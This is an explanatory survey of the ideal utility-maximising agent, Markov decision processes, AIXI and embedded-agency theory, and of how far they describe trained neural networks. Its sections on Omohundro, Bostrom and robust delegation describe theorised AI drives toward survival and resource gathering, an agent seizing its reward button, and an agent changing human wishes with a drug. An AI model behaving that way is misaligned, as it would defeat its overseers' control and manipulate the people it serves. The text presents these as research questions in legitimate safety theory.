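# The ideal utility-maximising agent and real learned AI systems

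## The ideal agent and the toy worlds it came from

In economics and artificial intelligence, an ideal agent is a theoretical decision-maker with a fixed goal, unlimited power to calculate, and a clean separation from the world it acts on. It always picks the option that serves its goal best on average. Much of the theory about advanced AI is based on this agent, including the arguments that a capable enough system would resist shutdown or gather resources whatever its purpose. The AI systems in use today are mostly neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. Their behaviour comes from training, not from a written goal and a procedure for pursuing it. Researchers disagree about how much of what is true of the ideal agent is also true of these learned systems, and the answer may differ from one feature of the ideal to another.

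### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In symbols it is a function u from a set of outcomes to the real numbers. An act seldom guarantees one outcome, so the agent also needs a way to score gambles. Expected utility does this: take the utility of each outcome, multiply it by the probability of that outcome given the act, and add up the results. For an act a,

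EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o), summing over the outcomes o.

An expected utility maximiser always picks an act with the highest expected utility. If a ticket brings an outcome of utility 10 with probability 0.3, and otherwise an outcome of utility 0, its expected utility is 3, so the agent would prefer a guaranteed outcome of utility 4.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the classic reason why preferences should take this form, a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, tiny changes in probability do not abruptly reverse them, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportion does not change which one it prefers. Then there is a utility function for which the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. Preferences that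 a single utility function can represent in this way are called coherent.

The theorem determines the utility function u only up to its scale and zero point. For any a above zero, au + b describes the same agent as u, so it means nothing to call one outcome "twice as good" as another. The theorem also derives the function from the agent's preferences. An agent that meets the four conditions behaves as if it were maximising something, but it need not contain the function.

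### A corridor with two coins

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's classic textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the kind of toy world that much of the theory uses.

A Markov decision process is a world of states, actions and rewards in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r. The reward is the number that the environment returns after an action. The Markov condition is a requirement on how the states are defined, since each state has to include everything about the past that still affects what happens next.

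A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation. In symbols, π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. To compare policies one adds up the rewards they bring, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

This sum is called the return. A policy is optimal if its expected return from every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Every finite Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy.

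One toy world is a corridor of four cells. The agent starts in the first cell, which contains a coin worth 1. The fourth cell contains a coin worth 2. From any of the first three cells, the agent can step forward, which earns nothing. In a cell with a coin, it can pick the coin up, which ends the run.

Taking the near coin gives a return of 1. Walking gives three rewards of zero and then a reward of 2 discounted three times, so the return is 2γ³. With a discount of 0.9, this is 2 × 0.729 = 1.458, so the optimal agent walks. With a discount of 0.7, it is 2 × 0.343 = 0.686, so the optimal agent takes the near coin. The optimal choice changes where 2γ³ = 1, at a discount of about 0.794.

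In a larger world nobody could list all the policies, so the usual method works backwards from the end. Let V(s) be the best expected return available from state s. Then

V(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of the expected value of r + γV(s′).

This is the Bellman optimality equation. At a discount of 0.9, the fourth cell is worth 2, the third 1.8, the second 1.62, and the first the larger of 1 (pick up the coin) and 1.458 (walk). Once the agent has these values, it needs to look only one step ahead, because the value of the next cell already includes later rewards. The equation accounts for chance by weighting each outcome by its probability. If the far coin sticks to the floor four times in ten and the agent gets only one try, the walk is worth 0.6 × 1.458, or about 0.875, so the agent picks up the first coin even at a discount of 0.9.

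The return over a whole run is the utility here, so the optimal agent in the corridor is an expected utility maximiser. Reward is still different from utility. Adding 1 to the utility of every complete run doesn't change the agent's choice, as the theorem implies, but adding 1 to every single reward can. With the discount at 0.7, the near coin then gives a return of 2, while the walk gives 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 3 × 0.343 = 3.219. The agent now walks, because the longer run collects the extra 1 more times.

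### What the corridor supplies for free

The corridor's designer has settled several hard matters before the agent does anything, beginning with the goal. The designer assigned the coins their values and also chose the discount, which determined the agent's behaviour above. Sutton and Barto's chapter treats rewards as external to the agent because they define the task, so the agent must not be able to change them at will. It does this even for animals, whose rewards presumably arise inside their bodies. The convention is still current, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also introduces the reward signal as what defines the agent's goal.

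The designer also writes the list of actions. The corridor agent can only step and pick things up, so it cannot chip at the wall, ask the experimenter for a third coin, or change γ to 1.

The modeller also has to draw a line between the agent and its environment. The textbook rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, so a robot's motors and sensors are outside the agent, as are a person's muscles and skeleton. The line can be drawn in different places for different purposes. In an exercise about driving, it could be at the pedals and steering wheel, the tyres, the driver's muscles, or the choice of destination. The modeller settles on one place when choosing the states, actions and rewards, and the line does not move after that.

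Finally, the world cannot alter the agent; it can only send it a state and a reward. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. If its battery runs flat, the robot receives a reward of −3, somebody rescues and recharges it, and it carries on with the same task. The model has no way to represent a technician installing different software during the rescue.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) lists two further simplifying assumptions, that the agent sees the complete state of the world and that the rules of the world never change. Theorists often relax the first by letting the agent see only a noisy observation and form beliefs about the hidden state. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto present the framework as a considerable abstraction and describe optimal behaviour as "an ideal that agents can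 only approximate".

### A theory of worlds without a theory of agents

The description of the corridor above specifies the cells, the coins and the moves, but almost nothing about the agent except that it does whatever scores best. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the whole field is like this. The field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process or one of its close relatives, but the paper finds no clear equivalent for an agent. According to the paper, a popular algorithm such as Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, is only one way an agent could work, and tells us as little about agents in general as one particular maze tells us about environments in general.

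They call this habit the environment spotlight, and it causes practical problems. Researchers struggle even to define the difference between agents that use a model of their world and agents that do not. The field also lacks a general language for studying where an agent ends and its environment begins, or how limited resources affect an agent.

Their second complaint is that learning is usually treated as a search for the solution to a task, which ends when the agent finds it. They would rather study agents that keep adapting. Their third concerns the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Abel and colleagues are milder here, asking only that people understand what accepting the hypothesis commits them to. They rely on a 2023 result by Bowling and colleagues, which shows that a reward function of the standard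 kind can capture a set of preferences if and only if those preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth about how delay affects them. Someone who holds that happiness and justice cannot be weighed against each other violates the condition that any two options be comparable, so no reward function can faithfully encode that person's goals.

Other researchers have since tried to fill the gap. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a mapping, possibly random, from the history of the interaction to the next action, and an environment as a mapping from the history to the next observation. These definitions are precise but, as the paper points out, symmetrical, so swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every environment, including the corridor, into an agent. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment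 systems* (2026) proposes a canonical model of the agent as the smallest one that optimally predicts its actions from its observations. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, look instead to evolution and to thermodynamic theories of the origin of life. These proposals have little in common beyond the gap they address, and without an agreed alternative, "whatever maximises the reward" remains the easy default definition of an agent.

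### From economics to AI safety

The default is much older than reinforcement learning. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces it to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and not about ends. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld added probability, proposing that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. In the eighteenth, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, and in the twentieth, von Neumann and Morgenstern supplied the axioms. When AI began as a field in the 1940s and 1950s, some researchers wanted to imitate human thought, but the field settled on rationality. On this view, the better a machine is at choosing actions likely to achieve its objectives, the more intelligent it is. Russell calls the result the standard model of AI, in which people supply the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Reinforcement learning is one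 instance, with a reward function as the objective.

Economists had meanwhile found that their rational agent described people poorly, but some AI researchers still took it as a blueprint. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, quotes the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman on the field's ambition to build "a synthetic homo economicus".

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who ran a company working on self-improving software, turned the ideal agent from a blueprint into a forecast. In a 2007 conference talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that classical economic theory would describe AIs much better than it describes humans. His paper *The basic AI drives* (2008) extended the claim to sufficiently advanced systems of any design. When he presented that paper, in a talk transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*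 (2009), he said he did not care whether the system consisted of neural nets, theorem provers or anything else. He argued that self-improving systems would remove their own exploitable inconsistencies and so become rational economic agents. His further predictions, though, all start from an agent that is already rational in this sense.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes less about the agent in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He takes intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and treats an agent's final goals as a separate matter that can vary freely. He allows that an agent may have little reason to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs if it does not expect to meet anyone who could exploit them. He still assumes that the agent has final goals and that one can predict its behaviour by asking what would serve them. Both writers conclude that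 such agents would tend to seek survival and resources.

In the textbook, the ideal agent is a target in a fully specified world. Omohundro and Bostrom instead use it to predict how machines that nobody has built would behave. They dropped some of the corridor's simplifications and kept others. Omohundro's chess-playing robot can rewrite its own code, and a person can try to unplug it, so the world can alter this agent. He also treats utility functions as physical objects that need storage space and protection. But the robot still starts with a definite goal, winning chess games, and still chooses actions by working out which ones serve that goal.

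### How training makes a neural network

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or codes for the words of a text, and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by values called weights, adds up the results and an offset, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs, and the last layer's output is the network's answer. The weights typically start random, so the network's first answers are useless.

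Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Naudé explains that, for a network that sorts images into classes, an algorithm called back-propagation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. For each weight, it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Engineers choose the data, the loss and the shape of the network, but training sets the weights, and engineers often cannot tell from the weights how the finished network reaches its answers.

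In reinforcement learning, a reward takes the place of the loss. Suppose a network controls the corridor agent. In the first cell it steps forward with probability q and otherwise takes the near coin, and once it has set off it always collects the far coin. At a discount of 0.9 its expected return is 1.458q + (1 − q), which equals 1 + 0.458q, so training pushes q up. At a discount of 0.7 the expected return is 1 − 0.314q, so training pushes q down. In both cases the network ends up acting much like the optimal agent.

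However, the reward and the discount are part of the training program, and the finished network contains only its weights. If the network's only input is the number of its current cell, it will keep walking to the fourth cell even after someone removes the coin there. An ideal agent that knew the coin was gone would take the near coin instead. Levine warns against assuming that a network trained on a reward adopts that reward as its own goal.

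A language model is trained with rewards only after it has learned to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text. In this first stage, its loss falls as it gives more probability to what people actually wrote. Developers then train it to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. Levine notes that in recent years they have added training to shape the model's character, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. The rewards therefore act on a system that can already imitate a great deal of human writing, including writing by and about people who pursue goals.

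### Where the ideal and the real may differ

Five features of the ideal agent are worth keeping apart, because a learned system could have some of them and lack others.

| Feature | In the ideal agent | How a learned system might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | One utility function, the same at all times and in all situations | It pursues different things in different settings, or nothing that a single goal describes |
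| Search at the moment of choice | It compares the consequences of the available acts and picks the best | A mapping from earlier training turns the situation straight into an act |
| Consistent preferences | All its choices fit one utility function | Its choices reverse with the wording, or run in circles |
| Separation from the world | The world sends it information and cannot touch its workings | Its weights, memory and hardware are part of the world and open to change |
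| Unlimited computation | Every calculation finishes, at no cost | It has finite memory and a finite number of operations for each choice |

An agent that wants the near coin every morning and the far coin every afternoon may have consistent preferences at any given moment but no fixed goal. A theorist could still attribute a fixed goal to it by using a utility function that depends on the time of day. Theorists can nearly always do something like this if they can describe outcomes in as much detail as they like, so calling a system consistent means little without specifying which outcomes count as the same.

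Search is the feature hardest to infer from behaviour. Direct optimisation works out the best action when the choice arises, while amortised optimisation applies a mapping learned earlier from data. In the corridor, an agent that solves the Bellman equation afresh on every run behaves exactly like one that merely stores the entry "first cell: step forward". More generally, *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that an agent with a complete table of how good each action is in each state can act optimally without looking ahead or knowing anything about how its world works.

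The economists' definition never included search. According to the philosophy textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the principle of maximising expected utility concerns which acts an agent chooses, not how it chooses them. Habits and rules of thumb can be efficient ways of satisfying the principle. A perfectly ideal agent would not need to calculate, because it would already be certain of everything that follows from its evidence. The picture of a machine that runs through possible futures and picks the best one comes more from chess programs and route planners.

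An agent with opinions about just 50 independent yes-or-no questions faces 2⁵⁰ combinations of answers, over a thousand trillion, and without shortcuts it needs a probability and a utility for each. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation exactly would take the fastest computers of their day thousands of years. Learning programs such as TD-Gammon still play it with exceptional skill. TD-Gammon's training concentrated on the positions that come up in play, so it may well choose badly in a large fraction of all possible positions.

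## AIXI, and what fails when the agent is part of its world

A backgammon program starts with the rules of the game, but an agent in an unfamiliar world also has to work out what kind of world it is in. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an ideal solution, an agent called AIXI that starts with no specific knowledge of its world and has no limit on its computation. AIXI has become a common starting point for both theories of ideal agents and criticisms of them.

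### The equation

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combines two older theories. Decision theory describes the best choice for an agent that knows the relevant probabilities. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies probabilities for an agent that does not. At step k, AIXI's action is

aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, m is the last step of the agent's life, and the curly brackets show what each operation ranges over.

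The equation is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the world that takes the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. A program counts only if its output matches the observations and rewards so far, followed by those in the future being considered. A program of length ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations but never rules out a complicated one that fits.

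The rest of the formula describes planning. The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward in one possible future. Each Σ averages over the possible responses from the world, and each max represents AIXI then making the best choice available. The argmax at the front picks the action with the highest expected total. AIXI is a pure case of direct optimisation, with the whole history in place of the corridor's states.

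Suppose only two programs fit the history, a short one of 3 bits and a long one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and dividing each by the total gives 0.8 and 0.2. (The equation omits this division, which never changes the chosen action.) With one step left, AIXI can take a sure reward of 1 or place a bet that pays 0 if the short program is right and 10 if the long one is. The bet's expected reward is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, so AIXI bets, although it will most likely get nothing.

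AIXI also explores without a special rule for exploration. If the bet pays only 4, its expected value is 0.8, so with one step left AIXI takes the sure 1. With two steps left, it bets first. With probability 0.2 the bet pays, and AIXI repeats it for a total of 8. Otherwise the result refutes the long program, and AIXI takes the sure 1 on the last step. This plan has an expected value of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4, while taking the sure reward twice gives 2.

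AIXI's predictions have a strong guarantee, as Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They are never much worse overall than those of any computable predictor. If that predictor is a 30-bit program, AIXI's total extra loss is at most about 30 bits, however long it runs. The guarantees for its actions are weaker. They all assume that the real world is among the programs AIXI considers, and the most interesting one applies to a modified AIXI that randomises some of its choices.

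### Why nobody can run it

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can identify every program that runs forever without printing anything. Therefore, no finite calculation can produce AIXI's sum over all the programs that fit its observations.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how far AIXI is from being computable. Some uncomputable quantities still have an "anytime" algorithm, which gives a provisional answer whenever somebody stops it. Its answers eventually approach the right one, though nobody can tell when they are close. AIXI has no such algorithm. Leike and Hutter think any ideal of a perfect agent should at least have one, because a model without one "would be useless to guide practical research".

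One cause is ties between actions. If the values of two actions agree to a billion decimal places, they may be exactly equal, in which case either action will do, or they may differ at the next place, in which case only one is optimal. Calculating more digits can never establish that they are equal. The other cause is the infinite future. Hutter's original formula for an endless life is conditional on surviving forever, and a program that has printed a million observations may still stop printing later. Leike and Hutter avoided both problems by settling for an agent whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best possible, and by calculating value recursively, one step at a time, much as in the Bellman equation. The resulting agent passes the anytime test.

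Hutter's cut-down version of AIXI, called AIXItl, does finish its calculations, and he shows that it outperforms any other agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t units of time. But it is impractical because its computing time is of the order of t × 2^l, and 2^l is already about 10³⁰ for programs of only 100 bits.

Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a computable program, but AIXI itself requires unlimited computation and is uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

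### The anvil problem

Hutter models the agent and the world as two machines joined by two tapes, one for actions and one for observations and rewards. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to someone playing a video game. The game can show anything on the screen but cannot alter the player's brain.

In a physical version of AIXI, the private tape would be chips in a box, perhaps within reach of the agent's own robot arm. Critics have suggested that such an agent would eventually drop an anvil on the box to see what happened. The agent could represent danger in general, since its hypotheses include many programs in which rewards stop forever after a certain action. It might even predict that a camera in the box would go dark. But it cannot represent the fact that the chips in the box compute its choices, and it could not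 learn this by dropping the anvil, because the impact would destroy the agent.

According to Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who works with Hutter, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would leave the anvil alone. People believed for centuries that their souls were separate from their bodies, and they mostly got along fine. Those people could feel pain, but Wyeth replies that AIXI could too, because anyone who builds a robot body for it has to specify the rewards and can make the reward drop whenever the sensors register a threat to the machine. AIXI would not need to know what the signal meant or what its body was. If the reward falls a little when a spanner hits the casing and more when a brick does, simple programs that fit this history will predict a big fall for an anvil.

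This reply seems right, but the protection comes from the engineers and covers only harms that they foresaw or that the agent has already felt in a milder form. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they know they have bodies. That supports Wyeth in a way, because it suggests that pain protects humans, too, more than a correct theory of the self does.

Pain does less to protect an agent from damage that affects its choices. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms. It plans its actions but does not predict them, so each time it would plan to behave properly and expect to succeed.

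Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant for such cases that Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. It ignores the record of its actions and recalculates what it would have chosen at each earlier step. If it chose "forward" and the camera shows the robot spinning, it can learn the mismatch like any other fact about the world. Engineers could then interfere with the hardware gently and reversibly until the agent learned that physical events in the box scramble its actions. The agent would expect a falling anvil to scramble them permanently, and would avoid it without ever representing itself as a computation inside the box.

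### Four difficulties for an embedded agent

The anvil problem is one result of a wider mismatch between AIXI and agents that are part of their world. Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper contrasts the video-game player with an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about. An embedded agent has no fixed channels for its inputs and outputs. It is smaller than its world, is made of the same stuff, and can inspect and change itself. Demski and Garrabrant group the resulting puzzles under four headings, which they regard as aspects of a single problem.

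**Decision theory.** AIXI's argmax requires a function from actions to outcomes. An embedded agent isn't given one, because its choice is itself a fact about the world and only one choice will ever happen. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, cares only about money, and knows its own source code. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

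The problem comes from the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". If this statement had a proof, the agent would find it and take the 5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent would not take the 10. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the agent's own logic can prove this. Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, the system can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the 5, without having made any logical error.

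Using probabilities does not solve the problem. If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, then taking the 10 has probability zero, and calculating the expected result of taking the 10 means dividing zero by zero. One remedy is to make the agent occasionally act unpredictably, so that it learns the results of each action from experience. But an action can have different results when it is a one-off than when it is a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may overlook a single unpredictable theft, but will not hire someone who steals habitually.

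**World-models.** The guarantees for AIXI's actions require the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses. An agent that is part of the world can't meet this requirement, because any model that fits inside it has to leave most of the world out. The model is also part of the world and can change it. For example, if the builders of a road will look at any map of its final route and then build the road somewhere else, no map can be right, however simple the road. Finally, a standard Bayesian agent is assumed to know every consequence of its beliefs, but a real agent might know the exact laws of physics and still have little idea what they imply for tomorrow.

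**Robust delegation** is the problem of handing over a goal to something more capable than oneself, such as a machine or one's own improved future self. Hutter expected humans to supply AIXI's rewards, because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Suppose they do this by pressing a button. AIXI maximises reward, and it can get more by seizing the button than by working out what the humans want. Moving the button into a guarded box inside the agent does not help if the agent still aims for a high output from the box.

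Demski and Garrabrant instead favour having the agent use the box as it is now to score the predicted outcome of each plan, so that a plan to tamper with the box gets a poor score. The programmers still have to decide what the box should score highly. If the score depends on human wishes, the agent might find it easier to change the wishes than to satisfy them, for instance with a drug that makes people want only the drug.

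**Subsystem alignment** is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against one another. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a search process tries out many programs and keeps those that are good at making pizza. One of these programs may itself be an optimiser whose goal is to knead dough. It scored well because kneading led to pizza in every case the search tested, but in a new kitchen it may keep kneading even if no pizza results. They compare this to evolution, which selected organisms for reproductive success but produced organisms that want many other things. Training a neural network is also a search through a large space of programs, so this problem bears most directly on learned systems.

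### Treating actions as data

*Embedded Agency* is an informal survey, and researchers had mostly assumed that the obvious repairs to AIXI would fail. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the most obvious repair. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as inputs and don't have to explain them. In their version, "joint AIXI", actions and percepts (observations paired with rewards) form a single sequence, and the hypotheses have to explain all of it.

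This makes the agent's own actions evidence about which program is right. In the earlier example, the short program has weight 0.8, the long program has weight 0.2, and the bet pays 10 if the long program is right. Suppose the short program gave the agent a 10% chance of placing the bet and the long one gave it a 90% chance. AIXI keeps its weights unchanged until it sees the result, so it values the bet at 2. Joint AIXI also updates on the act of placing the bet, which changes the weights to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, or about 0.31 and 0.69 after rescaling, so it values the same bet at 6.9.

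Joint AIXI's choices come from a process outside its own hypotheses, so it isn't guaranteed to learn to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their simple test world, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They used an earlier theorem about sequence prediction to prove that some sequence of actions prevents joint AIXI from ever learning this rule properly. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero, while the corresponding probability for ordinary AIXI stays above a fixed positive number.

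They also proved that joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic computable world, whatever actions are taken, provided that its probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled at every step to add up to 1. Without rescaling, they may add up to less than 1 because programs can stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to worlds with an element of chance, but the question is open.

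It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever produce one of the sequences on which it fails when it makes its own choices. The negative result therefore shows only that the repair can fail against an adversary, a weaker conclusion than critics had assumed.

### Agents that predict themselves

Learning from one's own actions is useful in a world that contains similar agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory on this idea. Each agent's hypotheses describe "universes" that include the agent itself, and it predicts its own next action in the same way as its next percept.

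Suppose two copies of one AI play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's move as independent of its own will always defect, because if the other cooperates with probability q, defecting is worth 1 + 4q and cooperating only 3q. A self-predicting agent can treat its own move as evidence about its copy's. If it expects the copy to match its move with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting 5 − 4p, so it cooperates whenever p is above 5/7 (about 0.71), which includes the case of perfect copies, where p is 1.

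Philosophers have long disputed whether this is rational. Causal decision theorists object that cooperating does nothing to make the copy cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, under which an agent should pick the action it would be best to learn it had taken. They add that a program for a universe with two similar agents can describe their common part once, so it tends to be shorter than one for a universe with two unrelated agents. They prove that an agent that favours short programs will therefore start out expecting some connection between its own behaviour and that of its surroundings.

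These agents' predictions become accurate, and their behaviour settles into a kind of equilibrium, if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the real universe a probability above zero from the start. This condition is hard to meet. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a list of strategies that the other might use. Ann works out her best strategy against her list, but it is missing from Bob's. If Bob adds it, his own best strategy may change to one that is missing from Ann's list, and this can repeat without end.

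Reflective oracles stop this regress. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, such as whether a given program will print A with a probability above one half. It can avoid contradiction by answering at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to print A or B, then prints the other letter. If the oracle always answers A, the program always prints B, and the other way round, so either fixed answer is wrong. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program prints each letter with a probability of exactly one half, and the definition allows either answer for a tie.

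*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses the device to give Ann and Bob lists that are complete from the start. The paper's class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players with reasonable beliefs about that class. In a repeated game with known rules, such players learn to predict one another and come close to a Nash equilibrium, so none of them could gain much by changing strategy alone.

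A version of the result holds even for players who do not know the rules or that there are other players. These players use Thompson sampling. They pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act on it for a while, and then pick again.

Reflective oracles repair a defect in AIXI, because the agent and its rivals are now the same kind of thing as the rest of the world, and the agent's hypotheses can include both itself and its rivals. At least one reflective oracle also has an anytime algorithm. But all the players have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they think it is sensible for an agent that is modelling itself. The players also still have unlimited computing power. Meulemans and colleagues replace the oracle with a universal predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants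 use the same predictor, and they prove that such a predictor exists.

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth adds a reflective oracle to joint AIXI. The agent's own hypotheses can then generate its choices, so there is no need to treat those choices as an adversary's. The new agent can also handle the radioactive room without a special patch, because it can predict that it would act badly there.

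It does this by planning only one step ahead and relying on a prediction of what it will do afterwards, so it can reject a good plan because it doubts that it will follow through. For example, an agent that is an excellent swimmer may want to reach a nearby island. Once in the water it could swim or choose to sink, and if it does not trust itself to swim, it may never jump in and find out. An agent that planned the whole trip in advance, as AIXI does, would jump. Wyeth offered a proof that an agent with enough trust in itself does nearly as well as the ideal, but he has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated.

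### An agent computed by its world

The agents above still compute outside their world. Orseau and Ring had tried a more thorough fix in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They began by letting the world rewrite the agent. At each step, the agent proposes its next version, and the world determines the actual one. With this change alone, no agent can do at least as well as every other agent in all worlds, because for any agent there is a world that gives it no reward and gives every other agent full reward.

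Orseau and Ring then removed the agent's separate computer, so that the world itself carries out the agent's computation. All that is left to choose is the initial program π₁, of at most l bits. The best one has the highest value V(π₁), where

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × (γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)).

Here ρ is the probability that the world turns the agent into πₜ, given its history. The utility function u scores that history, and γₜ sets how much step t counts. The formula has no separate term for actions and no maximisation after the choice of π₁.

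One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple local rule. The agent is a patch of cells, and it earns 1 for each step in which a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns called gliders arrive from outside and can destroy the heart, which is how the theory would represent a danger like a falling anvil. The best initial patch is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may need to learn about its surroundings and react to them.

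The puzzles about self-reference also disappear, but only because Orseau and Ring compare the candidate programs from outside. The best program may or may not reason about itself. Demski and Garrabrant object that this defines intelligence in terms of a sort of super-intelligent designer outside reality. The designer also needs ρ, a description of how the whole universe behaves, and Orseau and Ring admit that we have very little insight into ρ. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

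### Do these theories describe learned systems?

Every neural network is embedded in the world. Its weights and hardware are part of that world, its computation is limited, and other copies of it may be running at the same time. These facts do not imply that theories of embedded agency describe how neural networks reason.

Demski and Garrabrant worry that the people who build AI may be working with the wrong basic concepts of what an agent is. They are less concerned about real systems being "bad at counterfactuals", which they do not expect, and they point out that humans have no trouble taking the $10.

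Orseau and Ring's formula resembles training in that something outside the agent selects a program based on its results, and that program need not contain a utility function or do any searching. But training makes small adjustments that improve performance on particular data, whereas the formula selects, from all programs up to a certain length, the one that performs best in the world as a whole.

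Language models offer a closer counterpart to self-prediction. When a language model works as an agent, its earlier actions and their results are part of the same text, and one network has learned to predict both. Meulemans and colleagues therefore offer their agents as a theoretical model of today's AI agents. The comparison fits the first stage of training best. They point out that in the later stage, developers usually treat the predictor as only a starting point and reinforce whatever behaviour earned reward in the past. Their theorems do not show that a finished language model weighs whole universes by their simplicity, or that two copies of one would cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence of the other's.

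The largest gap concerns limited computation. Wyeth has come to doubt that the theory of AIXI can address it directly, because AIXI would never need a calculator or a scratchpad. Language models use both, and much of their skill at hard problems comes from writing out intermediate steps. A theory of reasoning well with limited computing power would have to explain when such steps are worth taking, which AIXI's equation does not do.

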